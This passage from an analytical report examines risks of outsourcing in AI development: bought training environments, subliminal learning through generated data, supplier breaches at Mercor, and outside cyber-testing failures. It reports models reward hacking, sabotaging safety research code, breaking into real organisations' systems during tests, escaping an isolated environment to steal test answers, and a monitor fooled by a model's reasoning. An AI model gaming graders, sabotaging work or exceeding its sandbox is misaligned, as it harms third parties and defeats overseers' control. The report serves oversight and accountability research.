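In a reinforcement-learning environment, a model may learn to get high marks without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Suppose the medical firm buys a simulated clinic in which the grader checks that a note lists every medicine the patient takes. If the grader doesn't penalise extra medicines, the model can get full marks by listing every drug anyone mentions.

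Reward hacking also occurs in environments that leading developers use themselves. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that was being trained to write code. It learned to make the automatic tests report success without solving the problem, and began doing so systematically.

A faulty training task can affect how a model behaves on other tasks. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a model documents describing possible ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments that they knew to be vulnerable. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to the original tasks. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work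 12% of the time.

The researchers had chosen weak environments and told the model how to exploit them, so the result does not show how often a bought environment would have this effect. They also found a fairly easy remedy, which was to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the bad behaviour mostly did not spread. A buyer could use this remedy without first finding the fault in the environment, although the model would still be poor at the task.

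Environments are in some ways easier to inspect than labels. If the vendor delivers the grader, the buyer's engineers can read its code, test it on deliberately bad answers and check the model's highest-scoring attempts for cheating. Inspection is harder when the grader is a language model applying a rubric, because the buyer has to predict which wrong answers it will score highly. Inspection also takes up engineers' time, which the purchase was supposed to save.

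### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Developers also train on text from other models, because it costs much less than text from people. They can filter out anything false or offensive, but the text may still pass on traits that no reader would notice in it. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in their 2025 paper of the same name.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to behave badly in general also passed on some of that behaviour, even after a filter removed numbers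 with negative associations.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student began as the same model. Their mathematical explanation is that when the two share starting weights, a small training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. The weights that produce numbers also help to produce opinions about owls.

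Later experiments extended the result to ordinary language. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects, such as microscopes. A second model filtered out any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was 18 points even when the original sentences insulted dolphins. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals in the main test, and for owls it was not statistically significant. The researchers used a single small model and studied only animal preferences.

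*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) challenges the idea that subliminal learning is a general danger. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the effect appeared only with additions of certain sizes, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

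The student's preference also depended heavily on the standing instructions it received. One student was trained with the instruction that it was ChatGPT. When given that instruction, it mentioned wolves, its teacher's favourite, in 98% of answers about animals, but under the model's usual instruction it mentioned them in only 1%. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%.

These results make subliminal learning look fragile, but they are less reassuring for a firm that buys data. Many companies use LoRA because it is cheap, and a company would normally fine-tune its product with the same standing instructions the product will use after release. The original experiments also found the effect reliably with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose workings Nief and colleagues could not examine.

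Two papers from October 2026 add evidence but do not settle the dispute. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight new tasks it tested, including writing lists of names, but the strength varied greatly. In the summarising task, a preference for whales passed on almost completely and one for giraffes not at all. The experiments used LoRA, so they do not resolve the objection by Nief and colleagues. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that students sometimes picked up a related preference instead of the teacher's own. A buyer who tested a student only for the teacher's known fault could therefore miss what the student had learned.

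Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the teacher directly. Both depend on the supplier. If the contractor in the medical example generates practice consultations with a model, the medical firm needs to know which model it was and what instructions it had. Text from an unrelated model seems less likely to pass on hidden traits, though the evidence on this is mixed. If a labeller secretly used a chatbot, even the supplier may not know which model wrote the text.

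### When a competitor buys into the supplier

A developer can check its data and still lose control of the supplier. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which labelled data for several of Meta's competitors. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI research group.

Scale's customers had no say in the deal, but it affected what they could safely share. To have data labelled, a developer often has to reveal unfinished products and the abilities it wants to improve. According to a Reuters report of the same month, *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal*, Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year and was already talking to other suppliers. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but said it had begun doing so before the deal. In July Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff.

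Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' information, and no public evidence shows that Meta obtained any of it. The customers left because they could not check whether Scale was keeping its word. Cen and colleagues list conflicts of interest among the risks of investment between AI companies, and this is one of the clearest cases.

Google could at least leave quickly, which Reuters' sources attributed to the way labelling contracts work. The loose, short-term arrangements that give labellers little reason to invest in quality also make it easy for a large customer to switch suppliers. A smaller firm with one supplier and a half-finished dataset would have found switching harder.

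### The Mercor breach

Much of this work went to a few competing data companies, including Mercor. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Meta was also a customer. In March 2026, a security breach at Mercor became a problem for all of these customers.

The breach began with LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. On 24 March attackers published two altered versions designed to steal passwords and access keys. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. They believe the attackers got in through a security scanner that LiteLLM relied on. Mercor's customers had no part in choosing either LiteLLM or the scanner.

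In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reports that Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Unconfirmed reports said the data might also include customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

Social Media Today, citing *Wired*, reported that Meta paused all its contracts with Mercor while it investigated a breach. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic also opened investigations, and that a class action covers more than 40,000 people.

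Mercor (2026) published its own findings on 25 June, saying that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. That is compatible with the lawsuit's figure of 40,000, which is less than 1% of five million. Mercor also says that the impact on customers' information was very limited because many customers have the experts work on the customer's own platform. The explanation is plausible, and the arrangement is a useful precaution for other buyers, but Mercor gave its detailed findings only to customers, so outsiders cannot check the explanation.

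Mercor's claim that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in the months after the breach is harder to accept. Meta had still not resumed its contracts in late July, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information and *Wired*. The claim can be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

These accounts contain no report that the attackers changed any training data. Changing it could have done more lasting harm, given how few poisoned documents Souly and colleagues needed in their experiment. A customer can learn of a theft when the thief publishes a sample or demands money, but would get no such warning if an attacker altered the data.

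### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It withheld the model from the public because criminals could use it to attack software. On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents it had seen.

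Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg, also reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that information from the Mercor breach helped the group find the model. The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

Anthropic confirmed to CBS News only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems, and said it had found no sign that the breach had reached its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* presents the events as a single chain from LiteLLM to Mercor to Anthropic. Mercor has confirmed the link between LiteLLM and itself, but the link from Mercor to Anthropic depends on Bloomberg's reporting.

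If that reporting is right, the effectiveness of Anthropic's decision about who could use Mythos depended on its contractors' control over their own staff. A leak from one supplier also made another supplier's access more dangerous. Anthropic could have reviewed each company's security separately and still missed the danger, because it came from combining the leaked information with that access.

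Most of Mercor's customers stayed after the breach. 茄子 reports that developers of base models provided about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, so the company could have been ruined if a few large customers had left together. That should give these customers considerable power to demand better security. Mercor says it has since begun auditing all the outside software it uses and monitoring its systems around the clock.

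Investors were not deterred either, and in November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also plans to open an office in Asia and seek Chinese model developers as customers. If it succeeds, another breach at Mercor could expose the training plans of competing developers in the United States and China.

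## What happens when safety testing is outsourced?

Unlike data suppliers, outside testers work with the model itself, often before release and with some safeguards switched off, because the developer wants to know the worst it can do. A tester's mistake can therefore harm people before the model is released, including people who have never dealt with either company. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests run by the same firm, Irregular.

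### Why developers use outside testers

One reason developers outsource safety testing is expertise. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that outside partners offer more varied test environments than it could build alone. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with about 45 employees, specialises in measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. It instructs a model to attack a target in a test environment, scores the attempt and recommends safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*.

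Developers also want independence and credibility. The Indian Express describes the goal of firms like Irregular as giving the public confidence in the models. Outside testing can provide credibility without independence, or the reverse. For example, a developer that always hired the least demanding tester would gain some credibility from the tester's reports but learn little from them.

The outside tester usually builds the environment, meaning the computers and files the model can use, and sets the network limits on what the model can reach beyond it. The tester also keeps logs and decides what counts as success. For example, the testing company Irregular sometimes gives a model an impossible task and scores the techniques the model tries.

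A developer with a transcript of a run can check the score by reading what the model did. But the transcript reveals an open network only if the model uses the connection. There may also be little time for checking. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it typically runs thousands of simulations before a release and has about 48 to 72 hours to do so.

### Anthropic's review

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Claude had entered real organisations' systems in six of them. Anthropic grouped these runs into three incidents, all involving test environments from Irregular.

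The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Claude could in fact reach the internet.

- In the first incident, Irregular's fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company in four runs, so it attacked the real one and got into a database of customer or business records.
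- In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems ran it during the hour or so before the library's own security tools removed it.
- In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began the review and had identified the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, though it had trouble reaching one of them. The other two had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so the problem had gone undetected for about three months.

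In September Anthropic disclosed that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which included evidence of a fourth incident, from January. Its staff found the transcripts in August while collecting material for an upcoming investigation by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The earliest known break-in had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months, and preparing for the outside investigation helped to uncover it.

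Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. The review found no further incidents as serious as the four. This is reassuring, but the review relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude. In a separate test, one type of automated monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

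### How the other developers found out

Irregular had other customers using its tests. The table shows when each developer learned of the problem and when the public did.

| Developer | How it found out | When it found out | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Its own review | 23–24 July, with a fourth incident in August | 30 July, with the fourth in September |
| OpenAI | Notice from Irregular | 29 July | 4 August |
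| Meta | Notice from Irregular, by Irregular's account | Late July | 5 or 6 August; accounts differ |
| Google | Notice from Irregular | Late July | 18 September |

OpenAI (2026) described an incident much like Anthropic's first. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model had internet access but believed it did not. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for it.

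Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an organisation that Meta did not name, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioning the company's safeguards. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

In May, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems by guessing passwords or using ones it found online. Google says the model stopped in all three cases (TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*). One of the companies had the same name as a fictional target, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Google told the authorities but did not publicly confirm the break-ins until *The Wall Street Journal* reported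 them. It had thought the break-ins did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

Constantin (2026) writes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular informed all four developers. But Anthropic's dates suggest that Anthropic first told Irregular, on 27 July, and that Irregular told OpenAI two days later. The tester learned of a fault in its own environment from a customer, which had investigated only because of an unrelated incident at a competitor.

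### One fault or several?

Irregular says that the problem came from a single scenario and that all the later disclosures concern the issue Anthropic first reported. In it, a model plays a malicious employee trying to reach sensitive data at a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and did not realise that it matched a real domain. The instructions gave the model the correct addresses inside the practice network, and it used them in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful it went to the website at the real domain instead.

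This explains Anthropic's first incident and OpenAI's, and it fits Google's, but it does not fully explain Anthropic's other incidents. Anthropic says each of its first three involved a different fictional scenario, and neither the software package nor the scan of 9,000 targets depended on a matching name. All of these incidents depended on the open internet connection. It is therefore reasonable to call the connection "one fault", but "one scenario" seems too narrow.

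The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that a shared cause does not make several break-ins a single incident. Irregular can use a count of causes to decide what to repair, but the public needs a count of break-ins to know how many organisations Irregular harmed, and it gave no total.

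Woodward also points out that Irregular offers three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and the possibility that new domains appear after a test is written. He argues that only one can be right, but the first two are compatible, since a person can easily overlook an obscure website. He makes a better criticism of the remedy, which is to recheck names before each run. This would catch domains that had appeared since the last check, but a reviewer who missed an existing website once could miss it again.

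### Who was checking the connection?

The four conditions for control help separate what the companies could not do from what they could have done but did not. Both companies had the *goal* of keeping the model inside the practice network, but neither made it a rule for the model. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. They only described the internet as unavailable, which may have made a rule against using it seem unnecessary.

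Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the factual claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise.

Both companies had the power to act. Irregular could have closed the connection, and Anthropic stopped its tests within a day of starting to investigate.

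*Observability* was worse. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. The six runs in the first three incidents were about one in 23,500 of the runs it eventually examined. Someone reading transcripts at random would have needed to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

Before the first run, an engineer could have checked that the test environment had no internet connection by trying to load a public website from inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of this kind would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Irregular says that monitoring a cyberattack test is difficult because existing tools flag the attacks that the model is supposed to make. That is a fair point about judging a model's behaviour, but checking for an internet connection does not require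 judging behaviour.

The companies' *process model* was wrong because both believed the network was sealed. The prompt then misled Claude with the same error, much as the indicator light at Three Mile Island misled the plant's operators.

It is still unclear exactly how the two companies came to be wrong. Anthropic blames both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about. A misunderstanding suggests that the companies had different ideas of what the setting should be, whereas a misconfiguration suggests that they agreed on it and someone set it incorrectly. Irregular says that it made internet access available unintentionally, but also promises to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers. Clearer documents would help with a misunderstanding, but only checking the machines would reliably catch a misconfiguration.

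There is some evidence that outsourcing made the problem easier to miss. From April, Anthropic had been strengthening its own security by moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work and setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The company admits that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". However, when Anthropic later examined its internal tests, it found several misconfigured environments that models had used, none of which had led to a break-in elsewhere.

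The models were also partly responsible for the incidents. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but it later concluded that it had trusted what Claude said it believed too much. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding evidence that the environment was real. The model kept taking harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

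Irregular, by contrast, says the matching-name incident shows nothing notable about any particular model. Anthropic's conclusion is more credible because it is based on experiments and reflects badly on the company's own product. A sealed network would have prevented the harm, but Anthropic's model would still have been reckless.

### One supplier, several developers

Sharing a tester makes exposure less frequent but more widespread, because the tester's mistakes can affect every developer that uses it. Suppose each tester has a 10% chance of leaving a connection open. If four developers use different testers, and the testers make mistakes independently, there is a 34% chance that at least one developer is exposed and a 0.01% chance that all four are. If all four use the same tester, both chances are 10%.

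A shared tester can also warn other developers quickly, as Irregular did when it notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. If each developer had used its own tester with a similar fault, Anthropic's discovery would have led to a fix in only one environment. The other developers might have checked theirs after reading Anthropic's announcement, but nobody could have told them exactly what to look for.

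A scoring error would be harder to notice than a break-in. If a tester used by several developers scored every model as less dangerous than it was, the developers' results would agree, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake. The developers might even take the agreement as confirmation that the scores were correct.

Because the developers compete, each sees only its own runs, and the tester may be the only organisation that knows how far a fault has spread. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether any other customers had experienced the problem. When Irregular later published its own account, it said it had waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly. Yet The Record's coverage of that account mentions only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so a reader could easily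 have concluded that only those three were affected. Google did not comment until 18 September.

Irregular may have owed its customers confidentiality, and it says the affected organisations were notified. But other organisations that use its tests or rely on the results also had a reason to know how many developers the fault had affected.

### Tests run by a government and by OpenAI itself

Another outside tester had a similar problem at almost the same time but noticed it much sooner. On 25 July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began a test in which it deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Some models went beyond the practice network. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's model.

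The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Like Anthropic and Irregular, the institute had not clearly told the models how they could use the internet. But it knew the connection was open and was monitoring it, so it found the problem in three days instead of several months. The case shows that an outside tester can notice a problem quickly, although one comparison cannot prove that monitoring made the difference.

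The Hugging Face incident, which prompted Anthropic's review, shows that a developer can also lose control of a test it runs itself. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models got around the controls separating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

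OpenAI's models were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that OpenAI had described as highly isolated. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face's database to get the answers. OpenAI controlled the environment, the models and the network boundary, so a misunderstanding with a contractor cannot explain the escape. In one respect this was more worrying than the incidents at Irregular, where the internet connection was already open, because OpenAI's models defeated a barrier meant to stop them. According to Anthropic, they did so by exploiting a previously unknown weakness.

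OpenAI did discover its problem sooner. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July, whereas the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. OpenAI's shorter delay may therefore be due as much to Hugging Face noticing the attack as to in-house testing.

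Even this in-house test relied partly on other organisations. OpenAI intended to allow network access only for installing software packages, through a program that it hosted but another organisation had made. The answers were on Hugging Face's systems. A developer that brings testing in-house gains authority over the environment and avoids one source of misunderstanding, but it still has to examine the components it uses and build barriers that its models cannot get past.

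### Independence and control

Hiring a contractor to test a system differs from hiring one to build or maintain it, because the tester is meant to judge the developer's product. Closer supervision by ValuJet could have made SabreTech's maintenance safer without making it less useful to the airline. But if a developer approves every task, controls the scoring and decides what the tester may publish, the test is little more than an internal one.

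The US Navy's submarine programme avoids this conflict because the Navy is the customer of the contractors it inspects, whereas Irregular's customers include the developers whose models it evaluates.

Developers can reduce the conflict by handling containment and leaving judgement to the tester. They could verify that the network is closed, watch for attempts to leave it and stop a run that becomes dangerous, while the tester still chooses the tasks, scores the results and publishes its findings. For the medical-notes tool, the hospital's computer department could make sure that a test had no connection to real patients' records without needing to know which consultations the tester had chosen or how it marked the notes.

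A developer that watches a test learns the tasks and could train its next model to pass them. It might also stop a run when the results start to look embarrassing. The tester and the developer can manage these problems by keeping some tasks secret until the test begins and recording the reason for every interruption, but this requires more cooperation than handing over a model. Irregular adds that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, so a completely sealed test could underestimate the danger.

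The 2026 incidents suggest that Irregular's network had too little supervision and that the company was not independent enough in how it disclosed what happened. A customer could have prevented the break-ins by checking the connection. Outsiders then needed an independent account, but Irregular timed its statement around its customers' announcements. Woodward complained that an outside reader could not disprove anything in the statement. The Record contrasts it with the UK institute's report, which named the models and gave the number of events and when they were detected.

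### Outside evaluators inside the company

Developers could also invite outside evaluators to work inside their companies. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having such *embedded* evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. ANI reported both commitments in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

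Embedded evaluators can use the developer's own test environment, so no second company has to build one or configure its network. They may also be able to question engineers and see failed tests that would never appear in a report to outsiders. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share the staff's assumptions. Leveson describes the same danger for supervisors who get too close to a project.

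Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced shortly before Amodei's commitment, gives an idea of the terms such work requires. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information. This access should let METR look for problems Anthropic did not think to look for. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but both organisations must agree to any extension.

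The agreement covers an investigation of past incidents, which a developer can accept more easily than an outsider's judgement on a model it is about to release. An evaluator who finds a serious problem a week before release needs to be able to keep working and report the result, even against the developer's wishes. Access to the company's records will not be enough if the developer can end the arrangement or withhold the findings.

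## What changes after release when the underlying model belongs to someone else?

An evaluation before release applies only to the system that the evaluators tested. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company can change it afterwards without the releasing organisation doing anything or, in some cases, noticing. The medical firm could sell its tool under the same name for a year while the AI company replaced the model inside it twice.

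### Six kinds of change

The most obvious change is that the supplier trains a new version of the base model and sends customers' requests to it. Suppliers often let customers request a dated version, which stays the same, instead of using a general name that always leads to the newest version. This only postpones the change, because the supplier eventually retires old versions and may also retire the fine-tuned models that customers built on them.

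The supplier can also tighten or loosen the safeguards around the model, such as a filter that blocks questions about overdoses. Any company between the model and the user can add standing instructions, and a host can pass requests on to a different host. Finally, the supplier can withdraw access to the model.

These changes invalidate different tests. The table works this out for the medical firm.

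| Change | Earlier tests that no longer apply | Earlier tests that probably still apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model update | All tests of what the notes contain | Tests of the firm's own software, such as whether a note reaches the right patient's record |
| Retirement of a version | The same as for an update, and the firm can no longer run the old version for comparison | The same as for an update |
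| Altered safeguards | Tests of what the model refuses, and of harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones | Accuracy on requests the safeguards do not affect |
| Added instructions | Tests of fairness, and of whether the model follows the firm's own instructions | Tests of the firm's own software |
| Rerouted hosting | Privacy and security checks, and accuracy tests if the new host runs a compressed copy of the model | Accuracy tests, if the copy and its settings are identical |
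| Withdrawn access | All tests of the notes, once the firm switches to another model | Tests of what the tool does when no model answers |

### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

The best-known evidence on updates is now mainly of historical interest. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these figures as proof that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

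Narayanan and Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero. They argued that GPT-4 had mostly switched from one habitual answer to the other. In the programming test, the June version had put formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running as it stood, and the original researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

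Chen and colleagues later repeated the first test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, which is about chance level. The decline on this task was real, but much smaller than the original test had indicated.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in a model's behaviour can harm a company that builds on the model, even if the model is as capable as before. A product that passed GPT-4's code straight to another program would have stopped working because of the formatting marks. If the medical firm's software expects one drug per line, it could lose a drug when a new version of the model puts two on the same line.

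Chen and colleagues also found that safeguards can tighten or loosen. GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. A customer therefore can't assume that an update will make a model more cautious. A more cautious model isn't always safer, either, since it might refuse to record a patient's account of an overdose.

### Instructions that nobody sees in full

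A standing instruction, or *system prompt*, takes priority over what the user writes. The developer of the base model writes the first one, and companies downstream can add their own, usually without seeing anyone else's. Asking the model for its instructions is unreliable, because some suppliers tell it to keep them secret.

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond differently to information in the system prompt than to the same information in the user's message. They told six commercial models which group the user belonged to, using 50 descriptions that covered characteristics such as religion, ethnicity and disability. The models then described various groups of people and ranked them in 40 scenarios about who should receive some resource. The researchers compared the results for each position with those from prompts that left out the user's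 group.

All six models gave more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater for larger models. In the ranking tasks, a system prompt could also move the ranking further from the one the model gave without the information.

Suppose the medical firm tested its tool for fairness with the patient's age and ethnicity in the doctor's message. A hospital's software supplier later adds these details to the system prompt so that doctors don't have to type them. The model receives the same facts, but the firm's fairness test didn't cover receiving them through the system prompt.

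The researchers could write only the instructions that a company building on the model would add, and they could not see the developers' own. The study is therefore good evidence that position affects a model's answers, but it cannot show how often instructions from different companies conflict in real products. Neumann and colleagues recommend that audits include system prompts, which would require every company that adds one to disclose it.

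### Where the requests go

A request can pass through several companies before it reaches the computer that runs the model. An *AI router* gives customers one account and one bill for many models, and sends each request to a host that offers the chosen model. That host may itself be a reseller. Every company on the route can read the whole request, which for the medical tool would include a consultation transcript.

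*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an experiment that traced what happens to requests on these routes. Moore is chief research officer at the security company Dragos, and his team put *canary tokens* into about two million prompts between July and November 2026. A canary token is bait that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, such as a secret web address or a working key to an empty Amazon cloud account. The team sent each token in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, so any use of a token identified the request that had leaked.

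Under30CEO, a business website, reports that the team also mapped roughly 2,000 routes by studying error messages and image downloads. Hundreds of the routes included a system the team could not identify. An ordinary customer would probably find it even harder to list every company that handles its data.

The most serious leaks came from break-ins at three hosting providers. In the worst case, attackers stole about 200 of the Amazon keys in late October. They tried some within hours and later used the keys for tens of thousands of requests, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. They also searched the accounts for stored data and passwords, and tried to add their own users so they could return later. One provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, which suggested to Moore that the attackers were copying requests as they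 arrived. None of the three providers knew about the break-ins until Dragos told them.

Other leaks required no break-in, because several resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts using its standard logging features. Moore's team sent identical requests containing secrets to the same model through different resellers, and found that people used the secrets sent through some resellers but not others.

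Privacy settings gave little protection on some routes. The *zero data retention* setting is supposed to stop a provider from storing requests and answers. A Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened secret links from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. This also happened when requests went through American hosts that resold the laboratory's models. Moore concludes that a privacy setting "only binds the first hop", meaning the first company to receive the request.

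*Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) reports that one link was opened from China 24 days after the team sent it in a request, and that several devices opened it afterwards. An automatic system might open links while processing a request, so an opened link does not by itself prove that anyone stored the request, but openings this late are hard to explain unless someone had kept it.

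A route may leak even if the experiment detects nothing, because someone could copy a prompt without using the bait and leave no trace. Customers also can't work out their own risk from the results. Two hundred keys were stolen across two million prompts, or one per 10,000, but the thefts were concentrated at a few hosts on routes that the researchers had chosen. The published findings concern confidentiality, so they do not show whether any host altered a model's answers.

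OpenRouter, a large AI router, responded by removing three providers, which it has not named. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, it also stopped offering zero retention on 125 of its connections to models until they pass a check, in some cases only as a precaution. The earliest break-in was in mid-July, so a customer that approved a route because of its privacy setting may have been wrong about its privacy for four months.

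The same model can also come with different data rules depending on how a customer accesses it. The cloud company DigitalOcean promises never to send customers' data back to a model's creator, and says the creator's own rules apply to anyone who uses the creator's service directly. The accounts of the Dragos study don't contradict this promise, but customers can't easily check it.

A supplier can also attach new data rules to a new model. Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report of August 2026 that its data rule for Claude Fable 5 would be unpopular with customers who expected zero retention. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions. Similarly, if a hospital forbids outside storage of consultations, the medical firm could not move to the new model without breaking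 its agreement with the hospital, even if the model wrote better notes.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a popular programming tool that lets users choose between models from several companies, including OpenAI. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that this was the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI also said it would not supply Cursor with any new models in the meantime.

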